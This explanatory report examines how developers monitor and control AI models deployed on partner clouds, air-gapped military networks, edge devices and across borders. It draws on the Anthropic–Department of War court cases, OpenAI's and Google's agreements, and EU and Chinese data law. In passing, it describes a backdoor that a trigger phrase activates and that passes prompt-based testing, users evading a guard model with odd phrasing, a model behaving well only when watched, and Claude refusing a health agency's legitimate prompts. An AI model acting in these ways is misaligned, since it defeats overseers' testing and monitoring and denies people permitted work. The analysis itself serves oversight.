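# Monitoring AI systems deployed in other jurisdictions or on edge devices

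## What a developer loses sight of when its AI runs elsewhere

Monitoring an AI system means measuring what it does once people are using it. Developers test their systems before release, but the results describe real use only roughly, because the tests take place in controlled conditions and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. They wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants, and found that the field's methods and vocabulary are still developing.

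A developer can closely watch a model on its own servers, but sees far less when the model runs on someone else's hardware, in a country whose law restricts what data may leave, or on a device that goes days without a signal.

Such a system usually involves two organisations. The developer trained the model, or built the AI system around it, and supplies it to others. The deployer puts the system to use and often controls the hardware it runs on. That hardware performs inference, which means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. From a distance, the developer learns about the system mostly through telemetry, the data that a system records about its own operation and sends to a remote observer.

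Suppose a company has built a language assistant for technicians who repair pumps and turbines. Technicians use it on 50,000 field terminals, where they describe faults, send photographs and let it order parts. Each terminal sends 200 requests a day, so the fleet sends ten million. At first, the model runs on the developer's own servers, and every request goes there.

### From the developer's servers to the field

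Monitoring is easiest in the ordinary case, where the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can log each request with the answer, the time and the account. It can also add a guard model, a smaller model that scores requests or outputs for signs of misuse or harm. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the old version within an hour. Anthropic's commercial service has much of this capability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene.

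Even here the developer does not see everything. Someone who read one request a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so reading a single day of the fleet's traffic would take nearly 21,000 people. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and it misses some problems. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude on a service the company ran itself. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it could hardly tell the first complaints from ordinary user feedback. On his blog, Willison (2025) quoted the company's further admission that its privacy controls had kept engineers from the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

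If the assistant moves to a partner's cloud abroad, the partner owns the machines and holds the logs, and local law may forbid sending technicians' questions out of the country. The developer still has a connection and can supply a new version, though the partner has to install it. But the developer can no longer see the text of the requests unless the partner and the customer agree to share it. Customers may be paying for that privacy. InfoQ (2026) described teams that had chosen Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, because their data never left the AWS boundary.

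A developer loses much more when a customer installs the assistant on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, so that data moves only by deliberate physical or supervised transfer. The developer has no live telemetry and can't switch the assistant off remotely. It learns only what the customer decides to carry out and hand over. A workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone should monitor in such an environment, and they record the question without an answer.

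The nearest documented case is Claude on US Department of War systems. According to the court, Anthropic supplies the model but cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A safeguard there computes risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. This evidence came from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a reason to understate its access and control because the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. However, the government did not contest the evidence. Months earlier, an unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had doubted Anthropic's claim that it saw enough of the Pentagon's use to be comfortable with all of it.

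The last move puts the model on the terminals. Each becomes an edge device, meaning hardware outside a data centre, such as a phone, vehicle, camera or field terminal, that runs the model itself. A terminal that spends a week in a valley without reception answers 1,400 requests before the developer can learn of any of them. The developer may also lose track of exactly what is running, because engineers often compress a model or rewrite parts of the software around it to fit it onto small hardware. *FALC* (2026), a framework for forensic investigation of AI systems, warns that rewriting can introduce errors, vulnerabilities or even backdoors. It also says that differences between the distributor's copy and the recipient's can be essential evidence, but a developer that holds only its own copy cannot look for them.

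A developer may still be able to see some of what its AI does on an edge device. Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local inference determines only where the computation happens. The device may still keep records, send telemetry, or pass some requests to a model in the cloud. Their concern is the privacy of people who use assistants built into operating systems, but the point also applies to monitoring by developers, because how much a device reports is a design decision. There is little research to guide that decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found 38 sources devoted entirely to generative AI and only one that covered monitoring at the edge, a study of safety-critical systems.

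Some developers refuse to let their models run elsewhere. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI explained that it would serve the department only from the cloud, and not on edge devices, so that it could run and update its own classifiers and verify how its models were used. This is OpenAI's own account of the contract, but the reasoning holds whatever one thinks of the contract. Open-weight models are at the other extreme, since anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer. The developer may have no contract, no customer list and nobody to ask for a log. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

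### Four kinds of distance

A developer's ability to oversee its AI depends much less on distance than on who controls the hardware, whether a connection exists, who may lawfully read the data, and how quickly the developer can act. A developer may have ready access to a server it rents on another continent but no access to one in a sealed room across the street.

Whoever controls the hardware can switch the system off or tamper with its records. The connection determines when information from the system can reach the developer. Whether the developer may read the records depends on statutes, contracts and its own promises to users. The developer's total response time is the detection delay, which is the time from an event at the remote system to the developer's learning of it, plus the time needed to get a correction in place.

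A developer can lose one of these and keep the rest. Some business customers buy AI services under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* (November 2026 version), this is temporarily available to eligible customers of certain advanced models and affects only the storage and review of data. Real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic. When such a customer uses Anthropic's service directly, the company still runs the service, its connection is unaffected, and it can block a dangerous request as it arrives, but it cannot later go back and read what the customer had asked before.

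Other losses bring a second one with them. Suppose the developer owns every terminal in the fleet, and every technician has agreed to let the developer read everything, but the terminals connect only once every seven days. A report of a bad answer then waits three and a half days on average before it can leave the device. If the developer has no fix ready by then, the fix has to wait another week for the next connection. The fault therefore stays in place for ten and a half days on average, during which the terminal answers another 2,100 requests.

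New versions can also be slow to reach a system with a good connection, because the customer may insist on testing each one before accepting it. The Department of War and its cloud providers do this with each new Claude model, and a cautious hospital or power company might well do the same.

### What the developer is looking for

How much this loss of visibility matters depends on what the developer wants to find out. Keeping the system accurate, catching people who misuse it, and noticing harmful actions by the system itself each require different data.

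Accuracy is the most familiar thing a developer loses sight of. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, making wrong decisions without crashing. The study drew on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. Teams in six of the groups tracked summary figures for their models' predictions, teams in five tracked the inputs, and teams in only four tracked outcomes, meaning what happened after the system acted. Teams often got the correct answers late or never.

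The same problem arises with the repair assistant. When it tells a technician that a valve is worn, someone has to open the pump to find out whether that is true, and the finding goes into the deployer's maintenance records, which the developer cannot see. Still, this aim mostly requires counts and averages, such as how often the advice about valves was wrong. The developer hardly ever needs to know who received the advice.

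Averages across a fleet can miss misuse. Suppose a contractor who wants to disable a plant's safety interlocks asks forty questions over two weeks, from six different terminals, and each looks like routine maintenance. The fleet handles 140 million requests in that time, so his forty won't noticeably change any average. To catch him, the developer needs to keep the wording of the questions for weeks and link them to one person. Anthropic says it keeps data on its most capable models for at least 30 days because some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests.

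When the system itself takes a harmful action, the user may have done nothing wrong. For example, a technician might ask for a pressure reading, and an assistant with access to the pump's controls might also change the pressure setting. The technician's question would not reveal this change, so the developer needs a record of which tools the assistant called, what permissions it had and what changed as a result. It would help to get part of that record from a source the assistant cannot edit, such as the pump controller's own log. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who worry that a model could behave well only when it detects monitoring. They group this problem with misuse under security, which is reasonable for a catalogue, but anyone choosing what to record will want to separate the two.

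Much of this information first reaches parties other than the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides monitoring data into data on how others integrate and use a model, on how people use the applications built on it, and on impacts and incidents. A developer that runs its model on its own servers gets a fair amount of usage data as a by-product, but it relies mostly on deployers to learn how people use other companies' applications and what happens afterwards. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index's point that developers do not know how others use their model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on.

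### Why others want the data withheld

The central difficulty in monitoring from a distance is that the data most useful to a developer is often the data that users, customers and governments most want to keep from it, so deployers have reasons not to pass it on. A full record of one request to the repair assistant, for example, might contain the technician's name and location, a photograph of the machine and a description of the fault. A developer could use that record to work out what happened, but a competitor could also learn from it which plant is down, and if the plant is on a military base, the government will want a say in who reads it. Nobody would object to sharing a bare count of requests, but the developer could learn little from it except that something had changed.

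The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's retention rule was a commercial version of this problem. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June and required 30 days' data retention wherever customers used them, including on partner clouds. Securosis quoted Amazon's warning that if customers agreed to retention, their data would leave Amazon's security boundary. According to InfoQ, customers who had chosen Bedrock for that boundary could either stay with an older, less capable model or accept different rules for their data.

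Customers pushed back. By September Anthropic had relented, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and OpenAI had announced its own system for safety monitoring without retained prompts. In November, thirty-day retention was still Anthropic's default, so "Drops" is too strong, at least for the policy at that point. Eligible customers had a temporary exception until Anthropic could offer them a way to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

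Governments may object to a developer's control over a deployed system as much as to its monitoring. In a March 2026 memorandum, the Department of War argued that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found nothing in the record to explain how the company could do so. But the worry is understandable in general, because the ability to stop a misbehaving system remotely would also let a developer stop one that is working properly.

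Some techniques let a developer learn totals from many devices without reading any single record. They are most useful for monitoring accuracy, where the developer mostly wants totals, and much less useful against the contractor with his forty questions.

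## Establishing what the developer can see and control in each deployment

Before designing any monitoring, a developer has to find out what it can see and do in each deployment. The main questions are whether it can read the requests people send or, if not, at least receive summaries such as counts, error rates or risk scores, and whether it can change the model or stop it.

What the developer can see and control depends much more on the deployment than on the model. The company behind the repair assistant could have customers running the same model in all seven arrangements below, yet have full control over some copies and none over others. The table gives the usual position before a contract changes it.

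| Arrangement | Read requests? | Receive summaries? | Change the model? | Stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Yes, within its privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's service without data retention | Software can check each request on arrival, but nobody can read it later | Yes, if the terms let it keep counts and flags | Yes | Yes |
| Partner's cloud | Only if the partner and the customer agree | Only if the partner provides them | It supplies a new version, which the partner installs | Through the partner |
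| Customer's connected servers | Only if the customer sends them | Yes, until the customer blocks them | It offers an update, and the customer decides | Only through a control that the customer leaves in place |
| Air-gapped installation | No | Only what the customer carries out | It delivers a replacement, and the customer decides | No |
| Model inside a device | Only those the device passes on | When the device next connects | When the device next connects, if the owner accepts | When the device next connects, if it has such a control |
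| Downloaded weights | No | No | No, though it can publish a newer version | No |

Zero data retention limits the developer the least, since it only prevents them from re-examining past requests. Suppose the repair company learns that people have been using an odd phrasing to get past its guard model. With thirty days of logs, it can run an improved guard model over 300 million old requests and find everyone who used the phrasing. Without logs, it can only look for the phrasing in new requests, so the guard model has to recognise misuse as each request arrives.

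Deploying a model through a partner's cloud involves a third organisation. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google's Vertex AI all sell access to models that other companies developed. A developer that supplies one of them needs to know who can read customers' prompts, who runs the abuse-detection software, and who is told when it detects abuse. The terms may differ between models on the same service, as they did on Bedrock after Anthropic introduced its retention rule, so a developer or customer has to check the terms for the particular model, and check them again when the model changes.

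A developer that sees little of the traffic directly learns a good deal from complaints, but complaints reveal some failures much better than others. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this after learning of the problem. People have good reason to complain when a refusal stops their work but none when a model gives them dangerous help, so a developer that relies on complaints will often hear that its safeguards are too strict and rarely that they are too loose.

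On a customer's own connected servers, the developer's software can report back and check for a valid licence as long as the customer allows it through the firewall. If an administrator blocks the connection, the developer can't tell whether they are hiding something or only doing routine network maintenance.

Running a model inside a device often involves another party, since the maker of the phone or vehicle may decide when updates go out. It can also leave the developer with an unrepresentative sample of requests. Suppose the terminals answer easy questions themselves and pass the hard ones, perhaps 30 of the 200 each day, to a larger model in the cloud. The developer can then read only the hardest 15 percent of requests. If the assistant gets a tenth of those wrong, the developer still knows very little about the other 170.

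When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer's last real decision is whether to publish them. The developer can attach a licence and may later come across signs of misuse, but anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

### Limits on paper and limits in software

A developer that cannot see how people use its model may still have limited what they can do with it. According to the California court, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes its behaviour, safeguards that work in real time, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Moving the model off the developer's servers affects each layer very differently.

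The effects of training stay with the model wherever it is deployed. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse a request, Claude will tend to refuse it even on an air-gapped network that nobody is monitoring, although training is never fully reliable. Real-time safeguards are separate software, so they work only where someone runs them, and the developer learns from them only if it receives the results. A usage policy binds the customer everywhere, but the developer can enforce it only if it finds out about a breach.

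The first two are technical limits, which make a use difficult or impossible. A usage policy is a contractual limit, which makes the use a breach but doesn't prevent it. The developer can respond to a breach by ending the contract, as OpenAI has said it could do if the US Department of War violated the terms of their agreement. How effective this is depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the service itself can end the contract and switch off the model the same day. If the model is on the customer's own network, ending the contract leaves the developer with a legal claim against a customer that still has a working model. Removal can be slow even when the customer wants the model gone. In March 2026 the Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

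### Claude on military networks

The Department of War uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. The department has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Most of what is known about Anthropic's access comes from the California court's order of 27 August 2026. The court accepted Anthropic's own uncontested declarations about that access without inspecting a system itself.

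On that evidence, once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The safeguard that scores each prompt for risk cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see those scores, so anyone at the department who reviews them knows more about risky uses of Claude Gov than Anthropic does.

Anthropic can still offer a replacement, but it has to train and submit a new model because Claude models are not updated like ordinary software. The department and outside cloud providers then test the new model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines for the model and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback and requests, so it learns only what the department chooses to share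 about how the model performs on military work.

A deployed model is static and, according to the declarations, cannot degrade on its own. The declarations were responding to a memorandum in which the department warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. But a model can become less useful without changing. A repair assistant trained without data on this year's pumps will give worse advice as more plants install them, and Anthropic would have no direct way to notice a similar decline on a military network.

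The remaining control is the usage policy. By January 2026, the version for the department's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

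The court record contains one clue about how Anthropic might learn of a breach. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so whatever the executive knew presumably came from other people or the press. Asking around is sensible when there is no telemetry, but the department later listed the remark among its reasons for distrusting the company.

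Michael also described another possible control, saying that Anthropic had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. The court took this as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operational decisions. It's easy to see why a military customer would dislike having to call, but it's hard to think of another real-time control that a developer could have over a system it has no connection to.

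### The fear that a supplier might interfere

The department's fear that Anthropic might interfere during an operation changed as the case went on. On 17 March 2026, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually argued that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". The department still worried about poisoning, in which Anthropic might train some harmful behaviour into a future model before delivering it.

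The California court rejected both versions. It rejected the first because there was no evidence that interference was technically possible. As for poisoning, the department tests each model before using it, decides when to deploy it, and did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found anything malicious. The court added that many other suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

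Anthropic's evidence that the testing for poisoning was good enough prevailed legally because the government offered nothing against it. That evidence is less reassuring as engineering, because testing with prompts finds only behaviour that some test prompt triggers. If a saboteur trained a model to give wrong coordinates whenever an unusual phrase appeared, and none of 100,000 test prompts contained the phrase, the model would pass. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried anything like this, and a customer faces the same gap in testing with every other supplier's model.

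A month later, on 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a different law, upholding the department's exclusion of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That act covers what "any person" might do to a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, whereas the law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do. The appeal court distinguished the California ruling rather than rejecting its reasoning.

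By this point the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department's fear seemed reasonable to the court because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

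The California order describes what seem to be the same events differently. In its account, the refusals the CDC encountered came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had helped to resolve them. On the operation, the court found that the record did not show what the executive's questioning was about. It treated as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department the company had no objection.

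The appeal judges were at least as troubled by unpredictability as by interference. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Katsas said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. His majority opinion later held that to "manipulate" a product could mean to operate or control it skilfully, with no bad motive. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that this reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Both passages appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

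The D.C. Circuit treated training itself as a source of control. It did not really disagree with the other court about access, since neither based its decision on Anthropic being able to reach a running copy of Claude Gov. On the D.C. Circuit's view, a developer that gives up every means of watching and stopping its model can still be accused of controlling it, because the refusals it trained in keep working. A developer that gives up monitoring in the hope of seeming harmless to a customer may therefore gain nothing.

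On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, while the California court's injunction blocks the other exclusion, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

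### OpenAI's cloud and Google's filters

OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the same department is very different. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers and keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. It also says that engineers with security clearances will help the department and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it does not explain what they will see or decide. This account comes from OpenAI, which supports it with contract passages it chose to publish.

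OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the same day that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the ban on Anthropic. The memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation followed three days later. But a company that runs safety software on a live service is much better placed to interrupt an operation than one that cannot reach its model. If OpenAI's account is right, the department allowed OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had. The department may have cared more about the terms of use. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused wording of that kind because it would have removed the company's two remaining prohibitions.

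OpenAI also claims that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. For Claude Gov, the California record largely supports this claim, although the model's training is a second safeguard. Amodei was equally critical of OpenAI's arrangement, calling its safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published and the court described. The two companies compete for the same customers, so neither's criticism of the other deserves much weight without evidence.

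The only sources on Google's agreement are press reports and a short company statement. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a person familiar with the agreement who confirmed that the department may put Google's Gemini model to "all lawful use", and the article says that this now includes classified settings. Axios also reports, citing The Information, that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google's spokesperson said that the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that Google "can't veto usage".

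If the reported term is accurate, Google might run the filters while its customer decides how strict they are. That could reduce what Google sees as well as what it blocks, because a filter relaxed to allow a kind of request may also stop counting those requests. A developer in this position would do well to separate detection from blocking, so that the software can still record the requests it allows. It would also do well to log each change to the settings, with the name of whoever asked for it.

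### Checking OpenAI's claim from outside

OpenAI claims that its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. "Independently" can only mean that OpenAI doesn't have to rely on the department's word, since everyone else still has to trust OpenAI.

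To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how much of the traffic the classifiers cover, how often they catch a violation, who receives the alerts, and whether those people can act on them. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on any of this. OpenAI may be unable to publish some of this information because the work is classified, which makes the claim harder to check but doesn't make it more credible.

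Even inside the system, classifiers could verify less than OpenAI suggests. Suppose an analyst uploads 10,000 phone location records and asks which phones visited the same building. The request would look the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or American protesters. The contract prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, so whether the request violates it also depends on what the analyst knew and intended, which the text doesn't show. The contract bars AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A classifier would have to know which rules applied and whether an officer had approved the result after it left the system. A cleared researcher could ask about these things, which is perhaps why one is involved. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI may be able to detect some violations.

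The company's hardware argument is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running at the edge, so a cloud-only contract rules them out. This is plausible for a drone flying through radio jamming, but much less convincing for a weapon with a working data link, which could take instructions from a model hundreds of miles away. The argument also doesn't cover a target list that a cloud model drew up in advance.

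A proper check would require an inspector who has a security clearance and answers to neither OpenAI nor the department. The inspector could send planted violations through the live system, record whether alerts arrived and how people responded, and publish only the proportion caught. If the classifiers caught all of 300 planted requests, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than about 1 percent of similar requests. Cleverly disguised violations might still get through much more often.

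Congress could require such inspections, but Axios found that lawmakers were moving slowly on military AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wanted more transparency about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the government awards a contract. Those checks could catch a poor model, but they would come too early to show whether OpenAI's monitoring works once the system is in use.

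### Questions to settle before signing

A developer has the most bargaining power before it delivers the model, so it should get written answers to the following questions before signing a contract for any of these arrangements.

- Who can open a prompt, and who has to approve it? The answer should cover the cloud partner's staff as well as the customer's and the developer's.
- What does the developer receive without having to ask? If the customer refuses to share any text, it may still agree to a monthly count of requests, refusals and high risk scores.
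- Who runs the safeguards, who can relax them, and does the developer hear about it when someone does?
- Who reads the alerts, and how quickly must they act? Claude Gov's risk scores are of little use to anyone unless somebody at the department has that job.
- How long may the customer keep running an old version while it tests a new one? If it takes three months over each replacement, a known fault could stay in use for three months after the developer has fixed it.
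- Who can stop the system, and whose agreement do they need? The methods can come later, but a customer that fears sudden interruption will want to know exactly when the developer could use them.
- How would the developer find out that someone had broken the usage policy? If nobody can describe a realistic way, the developer should treat the policy as a statement of what it hopes for.
- Do the same answers apply to the next model? Anthropic's customers on partner clouds found in June 2026 that they did not.
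- What happens to the copies and the logs when the contract ends, and who confirms that the customer has deleted the model?

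## Settling which monitoring data may cross a border

A customer can break the law by sending a log to the developer, even if their contract promises the developer every log it asks for. Whether sending a log is legal depends largely on what it contains, which is hard to predict because people type whatever they think will get them a good answer.

Suppose technician 4417 asks the repair assistant why the coolant pump at a coastal radar station has failed for the third time this month. The log entry is personal data under European law because the employer can look up who 4417 is. The repeated failures may also be a trade secret of the pump's manufacturer, which the law protects only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The government may regard the radar's poor reliability as a state secret. Deleting the technician's number would protect the technician but still reveal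 the pump's failures and the radar's poor reliability.

Different kinds of information need different permissions to leave a country. Privacy law offers several ways to send personal data abroad, and a manufacturer can share a trade secret with a developer that promises confidentiality. Only the government can release a state secret, even if the transfer complies with privacy law. Log entries that are harmless individually can also become secret when combined. For example, a month of request counts from one naval base might show when its ships were preparing to leave.

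Viewing a log from another country can count as transferring it, even if nobody copies it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, treats it as a transfer when a developer in Ohio opens a hospital's log stored in Frankfurt. China's regulator also treats access from abroad as a transfer.

### Europe's four steps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A European hospital that wants to share logs with an American developer must take four steps. The order matters, because a sound legal ground for the transfer doesn't make up for a mistake in an earlier step.

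The hospital and the developer first establish who decides what the monitoring is for. That party is the controller and has most of the legal duties, while a processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. If the hospital asks the developer to look for misuse of hospital accounts, the hospital is the controller and the developer is its processor. If the developer reads the same logs to learn how people everywhere get around its safeguards, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller too.

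Each controller then needs a lawful basis. A company can often rely on its legitimate interests, after weighing them against the interests of the people whose data is in the logs. A public hospital can't use that basis for its official work and would normally rely on its public task. Consent from staff is a weak basis because employees can rarely refuse freely. Processing health data also requires one of a few exceptions, such as providing care, and a developer's wish to make its model safer doesn't obviously fit any of them. A developer that wants hospital logs for its own purposes may therefore be unable to process them lawfully, even if they never leave the country.

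Next, the controller has to limit the data to what the purpose needs. If the repair fleet's guard model flagged one request in 10,000, the developer would have 1,000 requests a day to review instead of ten million. The developer would struggle to justify exporting the rest to investigate misuse, but it might be able to justify keeping them locally for a few weeks in case a later flag makes an old request relevant.

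The hospital looks for a ground for the transfer only after that. Since July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has allowed transfers to American companies that certify under it. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, so a cautious developer also signs the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. Anyone exporting data under those clauses must check that the receiving country's law doesn't undermine them. The GDPR has exceptions for situations such as a medical emergency, but they don't suit daily monitoring well.

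### China's thresholds

China's rules depend far more on volume. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued provisions with thresholds based on how many people's data a company has exported since 1 January of the current year. A company that exports ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people needs no special procedure. From 100,000 people, it must file a standard contract with the government or obtain a certificate, and from a million, it must pass a government security assessment.

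Sensitive information, such as health records and people's movements, requires the contract or certificate even if it covers only one person, and an assessment if it covers 10,000 or more. Operators of critical infrastructure generally need an assessment however many people the data covers. Exemptions apply to cases such as hotel bookings and emergencies.

Suppose all 50,000 repair terminals were in China, with one technician each. The developer could export the technicians' names with their requests and stay below the first threshold. If each entry also recorded the terminal's position, the developer would be exporting the movements of 50,000 people, five times the number that triggers an assessment. An engineer who added a location field in case it proved useful could delay the whole export. The regulator has 45 working days to decide after accepting an application, and can take longer,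 so the developer has to choose its fields months before it needs the data.

Sending any amount of "important data" abroad requires an assessment. The term covers data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. A company need not treat data as important, though, until the authorities notify it or publish a description that covers the data. For cars, rules in force since October 2021 list several kinds of important data, including video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and geographical data on military areas.

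China's Data Security Law also forbids handing data stored in the country to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval. A developer that must report an incident to an American authority could therefore have to leave the supporting evidence in China.

### What the developer still learns

Exporting raw logs gives the developer the most information. Its analysts can link the contractor's forty questions even if he asked half of them in another country. But the developer also becomes responsible for every name and secret in the files, and a thief could steal them all by breaking into one place.

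The developer can instead keep both the logs and the people who read them in the customer's region. Microsoft does this for OpenAI and other models it sells through its Azure cloud. Its terms, last revised in October 2025, describe a separate store in each geography for prompts and answers that staff may need to review. If the customer has deployed the model in the EEA, the Microsoft reviewers are also in the EEA. They can open a request only after software has flagged it or linked it to a suspicious pattern, and a team manager must approve access. The reviewer then confirms or corrects the software's judgement, according to Microsoft's description of its abuse monitoring.

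If a hospital picks Microsoft's "Global" deployment, its stored data stays in the geography it chose, but Microsoft may process its prompts anywhere it runs the model. Approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off, and can confirm this by checking that "ContentLogging" is set to false in their Azure settings. Software may still check their requests, and Microsoft may restrict their access if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse.

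OpenAI learns very little under Microsoft's arrangement, because Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. OpenAI would hear of a new kind of misuse only if Microsoft described it. A developer in that position needs a right to its partner's findings, or its own reviewers in the region. Even its own European reviewers would miss a pattern that shows up only when someone compares European and Asian requests. American authorities can also demand logs that an American cloud provider stores in Europe, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data the provider controls, wherever it keeps the data.

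Processing the logs locally reveals less to the developer. A guard model on the customer's machines checks each request and exports only a finding, such as "biological risk, 0.91". The developer learns how often the guard model raises an alarm, but not whether the alarms were right or what it missed. Exporting only totals across many sites reveals even less, especially with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result.

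Findings can be private too. Chung and Badhe count summaries, inferred facts and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) as private data themselves. A summary such as "surgeon asks about a colleague's HIV medication" contains no names, but in a small hospital it could identify both people.

Replacing names with codes helps in some cases. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on coded comments that an EU banking authority had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data need not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone, though the authority still had to tell the commenters that their comments would go to Deloitte. A hospital that keeps the key to its codes may therefore have more freedom to export findings. But if the text describes a patient with a very rare disease, a recipient could identify her without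 the key.

Finally, a trusted third party, such as an auditor in the customer's country, can read the full log and answer the developer's questions. The developer gets a human judgement on text it never sees, and can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the user really works in a laboratory. The quality of the answers depends on how well the auditor knows the subject, and the customer has to trust one more organisation with its secrets. An auditor that worked for several developers might, if their contracts allowed it, notice when a person moved from one developer's assistant to another's.

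### Tesla's driving data in China

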